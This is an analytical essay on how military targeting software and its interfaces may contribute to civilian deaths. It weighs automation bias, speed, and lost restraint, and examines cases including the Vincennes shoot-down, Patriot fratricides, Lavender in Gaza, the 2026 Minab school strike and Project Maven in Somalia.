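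The participants in the experiments were members of the public who read short stories involving civilian deaths. They had no targeting interface and no advice from software that could be wrong. Still, a designer controls how an interface describes a bystander. A label could read "unidentified" or "presumed civilian", and the second would remind the operator of the legal rule. Another of the experiments gives some reason to expect wording to matter, because support for the strike rose with the stated chance that the bystander belonged to ISIS. A direct test would compare how often targeting staff approved the same strike under each label.

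### The moral buffer

An operator may know that civilians are present and still feel little about their deaths. Cummings calls this distancing effect a "moral buffer". In the decision rule, it would reduce the weight the operator gives to the harm from a wrong approval.

Part of the distance is physical. Cummings draws on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In her account, 70% refused when they could see the person, and 35% refused when the person was out of sight. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who argues that people find it easier to kill from far away or through a screen.

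The software adds to this distance if people treat it as the decision-maker. Cummings gives the example of a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it to give advice, but overworked staff could come to treat its prediction as the decision to end life support. She also criticises a program for planning missile attacks that had a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature, which she thought made the task seem more like a game.

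The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Milgram's participants obeyed a person and had no decision aid. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible when software advised them but didn't attack significantly more often. The Israeli personnel preferred human advice, which is the opposite of what a strong buffer would produce.

An interface could also reduce the distance. A live video of a family in a courtyard may affect an operator more than a paper map with coordinates. A better-controlled test of Cummings's idea would keep the evidence and the advice the same and vary only how the screen presents the people at risk, such as by showing a number or individuals on video.

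### How speed can protect civilians

An interface that makes people work slowly can also be dangerous. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* believed that the Iranian airliner they shot down was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing. According to Cummings, the display didn't show how fast the altitude was changing. The crew had to compare readings from different times and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator, during a battle. Software that calculated the change for them would have been faster and safer.

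A tired analyst copying information between eight or nine systems can mistype a coordinate or attach the wrong photograph. A single interface removes many of those copying steps, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice a wrong entry. It therefore helps only if copying introduces more errors than it exposes.

Software can also detect people whom analysts miss. Kraus describes a live US raid in which a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The same ability could reveal a child near a target. Maven was at an early stage then, and more than half of its detections were wrong, so this one success is weak evidence of how often it would help.

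The most general argument for speed is that it frees people to think. *Kill Chain* reports that Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Project Maven, said analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks. If software screens the hours of footage that show an empty road, analysts can spend more time on the few minutes that matter.

For example, the fast screen finishes the earlier list of 60 nominations in 72 minutes with 1.8 wrong approvals, while the slow screen takes ten hours. In the almost nine hours saved, a second operator with a slow screen could recheck 53 of the roughly 59 approvals. If this operator caught 70% of the errors in those cases, about 0.7 wrong approvals would remain, compared with 0.9 for the slow screen alone. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because errors that survive a first check tend to be harder to catch.

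It is uncertain whether armies will use the time this way. Maven's published goals are to do the same work with fewer people and to make more decisions an hour, which would leave little time for a second check. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armies improve their record on civilian harm, but she also saw a tension between its speed and the need to assess thoroughly who is in the area.

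That tension would be greater in a larger war. David Deptula, a retired US general who supports these tools, told the magazine that he wouldn't use them against an invasion force crossing to Taiwan, where there might be thousands of targets a day. He argued that many of those targets would be far from civilians. But a US defence official said that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk. If armies drop civilian checks whenever the pace increases, operators will lose those checks when they have the least time to notice an error themselves.

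### More lawful targets

Faster targeting could increase civilian harm even if the software never made a mistake. Shereshevsky, summarising an article he wrote with Yuval Shany, points out that the laws of war allow armies to attack military targets but don't require them to. Armies often leave lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to find and attack them all. Shereshevsky and Shany call this "restraint" and argue that decision support systems weaken it by removing the limit on capacity.

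Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, which is more than 180 times as many over a year. If each strike lawfully kills some people nearby, the total can become very large even if every approval is correct. In the earlier example of the slow and fast screens, suppose every nomination is valid and each strike kills an average of 0.2 civilians. If the army carries out every strike, the slow screen leads to 1.2 civilian deaths an hour and the fast one to 10.

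A better warning label would do little about this, because the operator is making correct decisions. Shereshevsky and Shany therefore consider changes to the law. One is a presumption that a strike assisted by such a system is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is a rule allowing these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky accepts that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that stricter rules could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

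He describes the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether an army without these systems would cause much less destruction. An army that can't find specific targets might bomb whole areas instead. Leaving a lawful target alone can also lead to deaths. Deptula recalls that restrictive rules led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that with confidence, but a full account of civilian harm would include deaths that a strike might have prevented.

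The argument is strongest when finding targets is what limits the number of strikes. If an army has enough aircraft and weapons for only 20 strikes a day, a faster system can't raise that number. It could even help civilians by giving commanders a longer list from which to choose the 20 strikes that put the fewest people at risk. That would require a list that shows the expected civilian harm beside each target, and commanders who are willing to leave a more valuable target for another day.

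## What investigated strikes show about the interface

Unlike researchers who plant errors in an experiment, investigators of a real strike don't know in advance which advice was wrong. They work backwards from the deaths and usually learn more about the target than about the interface. To judge the interface, they need to know what the system displayed and what the operator could have checked before deciding. No strike discussed here has a complete public record of both. The fullest records concern two air-defence systems, and the older case dates from 1988.

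### A warship that recorded its own data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had intelligence warning of an attack that weekend.

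Aegis recorded its sensor data, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, could compare it with the crew's reports. The recordings show Flight 655 climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members had reported a descending F-14 fighter with a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft at the airport Flight 655 had just left. An operator had to move a marker by hand to keep querying the right aircraft, and had apparently left it over the airport.

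Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft. The paper gives "friend", "unknown" and "hostile" as examples of the identities a track can have in Aegis, but not "civilian". The system probably had the right altitude and transponder code and left the crew to work out what they meant. If so, the *Vincennes* is a weak example of people distrusting software. It would be a clear case of algorithm aversion if the screen had shown the word "civilian" and the crew had rejected it.

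The crew could have checked the altitude, but Cummings pointed out that they had to calculate its rate of change themselves. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led crew members to fit the data to the attack they expected. He also recommended considering a way to show altitude on the large shared displays.

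The case limits what one can expect from displays that only give information. Such displays protected participants in Rovira's simulation from wrong recommendations, but nobody recommended a wrong answer to the crew of the *Vincennes*, who reached it themselves from mostly correct data. A "climbing" arrow beside the aircraft might have stopped them, or they might have believed the military code anyway.

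### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In a third friendly-fire incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. These cases show people acting on a machine's wrong classification, but they cannot show how a crew would treat a possible civilian, because the three dead were allied aircrew.

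According to a British board of inquiry, before the crew fired at the Tornado, their screen showed the symbol for a radar-homing missile heading straight for them. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. A careful operator would have had little evidence that the symbol was wrong.

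The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found a series of human and machine failures, and faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. The Army preferred the automatic mode because it was faster, and made it the default in its 2002 guidance. Critics also said training relied more on rote drills than on judgement.

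In some of the incidents, however, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on the misidentified aircraft, so requiring consent did not prevent the error. Blanchard and Bruun warned about this kind of passive approval. Because so many things went wrong together, we cannot tell from the record whether a better display would have saved any of the three men.

The Navy's Aegis offers a useful comparison because it can do much the same things as Patriot. Both systems let people identify aircraft manually, and both can go as far as firing without human input. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services made different choices about how to use them:

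| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic mode by default | Several sailors help identify an aircraft, even when the system could do it |
| Training | Rote drills, according to critics | Stresses the crew's responsibility and warns that equipment can fail |
| Error in the shoot-downs | Crews accepted a wrong classification | Crew misread or misreported correct data |

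The comparison makes it plausible that habits and training influence operators' reliance on the system as much as the screen does. If so, a display that works well in one service may fail in another. But three shoot-downs, two by the Army and one by the Navy, 15 years apart and in different conditions, are too few to show which approach is safer.

The evidence about Navy training is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a manual dated 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* fired. Under the manual, crews who get no correct transponder reply must bring other aircraft to look at the contact or, if time is short, assume that it is an enemy. Distrust of the equipment can therefore still lead to an attack if crews must treat a contact they are unsure about as an enemy.

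### Twenty seconds a target in Gaza

The best-known claims about approval times come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation of Lavender for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers said the army used the system early in the war in Gaza to rate almost everyone there from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They said that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

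One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to Abraham's sources, the main check was that the target was a man. They also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had only a loose connection to an armed group, or none.

Checking that the target is a man might reveal that a fighter's phone now belongs to his sister, but even a careful check could not reveal that a male baker was a civilian. If the officer had no other evidence in front of him, his failure to recognize the baker as a civilian was not automation bias.

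A countdown does not clearly explain the 20-second reviews either. An officer who reviewed 60 targets a day at that speed would need only 20 minutes. Other duties may have filled the day, but it may also be that the procedure did not require longer reviews. If it did not, longer time limits would not help much.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions.

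The two accounts might be partly consistent if the 20 seconds covered only one of several checks, but Abraham's sources described very little checking after that. They spoke anonymously, and the military has not published review times or an image of the screen that outsiders could use to test either account.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International counted 156 people killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

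The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. Yet satellite images show a fence between the school and the base by 2016 or 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018.

An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, the analyst's system was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the entry.

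It is much less clear what staff saw on their screens in 2026. SAN relays a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review. Senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. But SAN does not establish that the school's entry was among those that displayed a warning.

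Bloomberg's sources said some staff at US Central Command relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. If those staff took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound, they made an omission error.

The remedy depends on which account is true. If commanders dismissed a warning on the school's entry, a clearer warning might have changed little, but a rule blocking approval until someone had rechecked the record could have stopped the strike. If no warning appeared, the screen needed to show when someone had last confirmed the site's use and which checks the software had not made. Both accounts could be true if commanders and analysts saw different screens.

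Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. But the fence and the football pitch were visible in commercial images by 2019, so images from that year should have shown them. Perhaps the officials' images were older or less detailed than that description suggests, or perhaps the school was visible and nobody recognised it.

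The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members, but it had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Unnamed officials described several preventable lapses to Bloomberg, including old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and overreliance on AI. No member of a civilian-harm team had reviewed the site.

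A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The White House dismissed the report. The mission's legal conclusion does not establish what an operator saw or how much Maven contributed.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Maven's interface could still have misled people, because software can work as its makers intended while users expect it to do something else.

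Even Maven's involvement is disputed. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian news agency Mehr, quotes a US senator as saying there was no reason to believe AI had played any part in targeting in the war, though she wanted to know for certain. Her statement conflicts with the officials' account and with *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary that says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

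If the commentary is right, Maven's involvement in the Minab strike is almost no evidence that it caused the error, because a tool that an army uses for nearly every strike will be involved in nearly every mistake. The case against the interface depends on the more specific claim that staff checked less because they expected Maven to find bad records.

Speed is another possible cause. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to cut hours of preparation to minutes. But the army had also reduced its civilian-harm teams, so staff had less time and also lost a second check. The available accounts don't show which change had which effect.

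After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. One person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. These checks could be valuable, but they could not have found the analyst's 2019 note without access to the system that held it.

### Civilian deaths after Maven reached Somalia

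*Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), describes earlier uses of Project Maven, including one in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

One survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

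In Shabibi's account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If it displayed nothing else, the fatal error was people's judgement that the vehicle was hostile. If it also displayed a label such as "enemy vehicle", the interface would have contributed much more directly to that error. Shabibi does not report which words or marks were on the screen, how long the commander looked at them or what else the commander could see. The case shows that detecting more objects is not always safer for civilians, because the vehicle might have passed unnoticed without the software.

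Shabibi also compares civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The blog post *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, relays these figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
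| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

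The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. If "1 in 7" means 9 of the 64 strikes and "1 in 5" means 31 of the 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Maven may have helped US forces find more targets, which would fit Shereshevsky and Shany's argument about capacity. But The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump had loosened the targeting rules for parts of Somalia in March 2017, and Bot Mutiny notes that the new analysis names this as another possible cause. The looser rules could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger to civilians in each one, even without new software.

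A change in the rules also makes the comparison less clear. The two years before Maven include about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones, while all of the later period came after the change. Comparing only those nine months with the later period would reduce this problem but leave few strikes to study. Changes in the fighting, intelligence or choice of targets could still explain any difference.

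Airwars's counts have changed too. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reported that in February 2020 Airwars put the number of civilians killed in Somalia since 2007 at between 71 and 139. The newer figures imply at least 104 deaths in just four of those years. Airwars may have found new evidence or reclassified some of the dead. If it learned more about the later strikes than the earlier ones, better information would partly explain the apparent rise.

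Official figures are not an easy substitute. In 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths. A Pentagon inquiry, later made public, found that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the inquiry also found that US personnel had followed standard procedures. People can follow procedure and still wrongly approve a strike, so a finding of compliance does not show whether the screen misled anyone.

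Airwars's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is reasonable. But the figures do not show that AI increased harm, and they are even weaker evidence about the interface. The US military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms. Some of the 153 later strikes may not have used the algorithms, and those that did may have used different displays.

### Records that would connect a death to a screen

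An investigator would need records made during the decision, because people may remember a warning that they never saw, or forget one that they dismissed. For Minab, these records would answer the main open questions:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The screen as it appeared at approval, including the software version | Whether anyone saw the age of the entry or a warning |
| Time spent on the nomination, and how many others were waiting | Whether staff had time to check it |
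| Evidence opened, with its date | Whether anyone looked at recent images |
| Warnings dismissed and recommendations overridden, with names and times | Whether a commander overrode a warning about the school |
| Data sources that the software searched | Whether Maven could have found the 2019 note |

Each record has limits when used alone. An operator may open an image without studying it, and a long review may only mean that someone left the window open. A log of overrides would not show why operators made them. Interviews could help explain why, but investigators should compare the answers with the log, as Fogarty compared the crew's reports with the Aegis recordings.

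The log of one strike can show what people saw, but not whether the interface usually leads to mistakes. Suppose the log for the Minab school strike shows that nobody opened a recent image. If staff also opened none for 900 valid targets, they routinely skipped that check. If they opened one for nearly all of the 900, investigators would need to find out what was different about the school. To make this comparison, an army would have to keep records of correct approvals and rejected nominations as well as fatal errors.

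It would also have to find out who died, because otherwise many wrong approvals would remain in the log as successes. This requires the ability to track civilian harm, which the DoD Inspector General (2026) assessed in a review, published in May, of a 2022 Pentagon plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025.

By February 2025, the department had hired specialist staff and written new policies, but it did not fully meet any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. Officials proposed major cuts to the programme that month, and parts of the department began to abandon the work before the secretary announced a decision.

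The most relevant loss was a data platform due to enter use on 1 October 2025. The Army stopped funding it after completing three of five planned development releases, which included a standard way to report incidents and store data. Commands were also supposed to use the platform to collect and share lessons from earlier cases.

The plan also aimed to reduce mistaken identification and cognitive bias. The Army reopened a school for "red teams", groups that independently challenge a plan, but the loss of contract funding threatened the school's future. The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Joint Staff disputed some of the findings and said the department still met its legal requirements, but the inspector general said the Joint Staff had provided no further evidence.

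The commander overseeing the war in Iran said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). A database of incidents might have helped, but it would not necessarily include what was on an operator's screen. To attribute a death to the interface, investigators would have to link the report of that death to the log of the decision that caused it.
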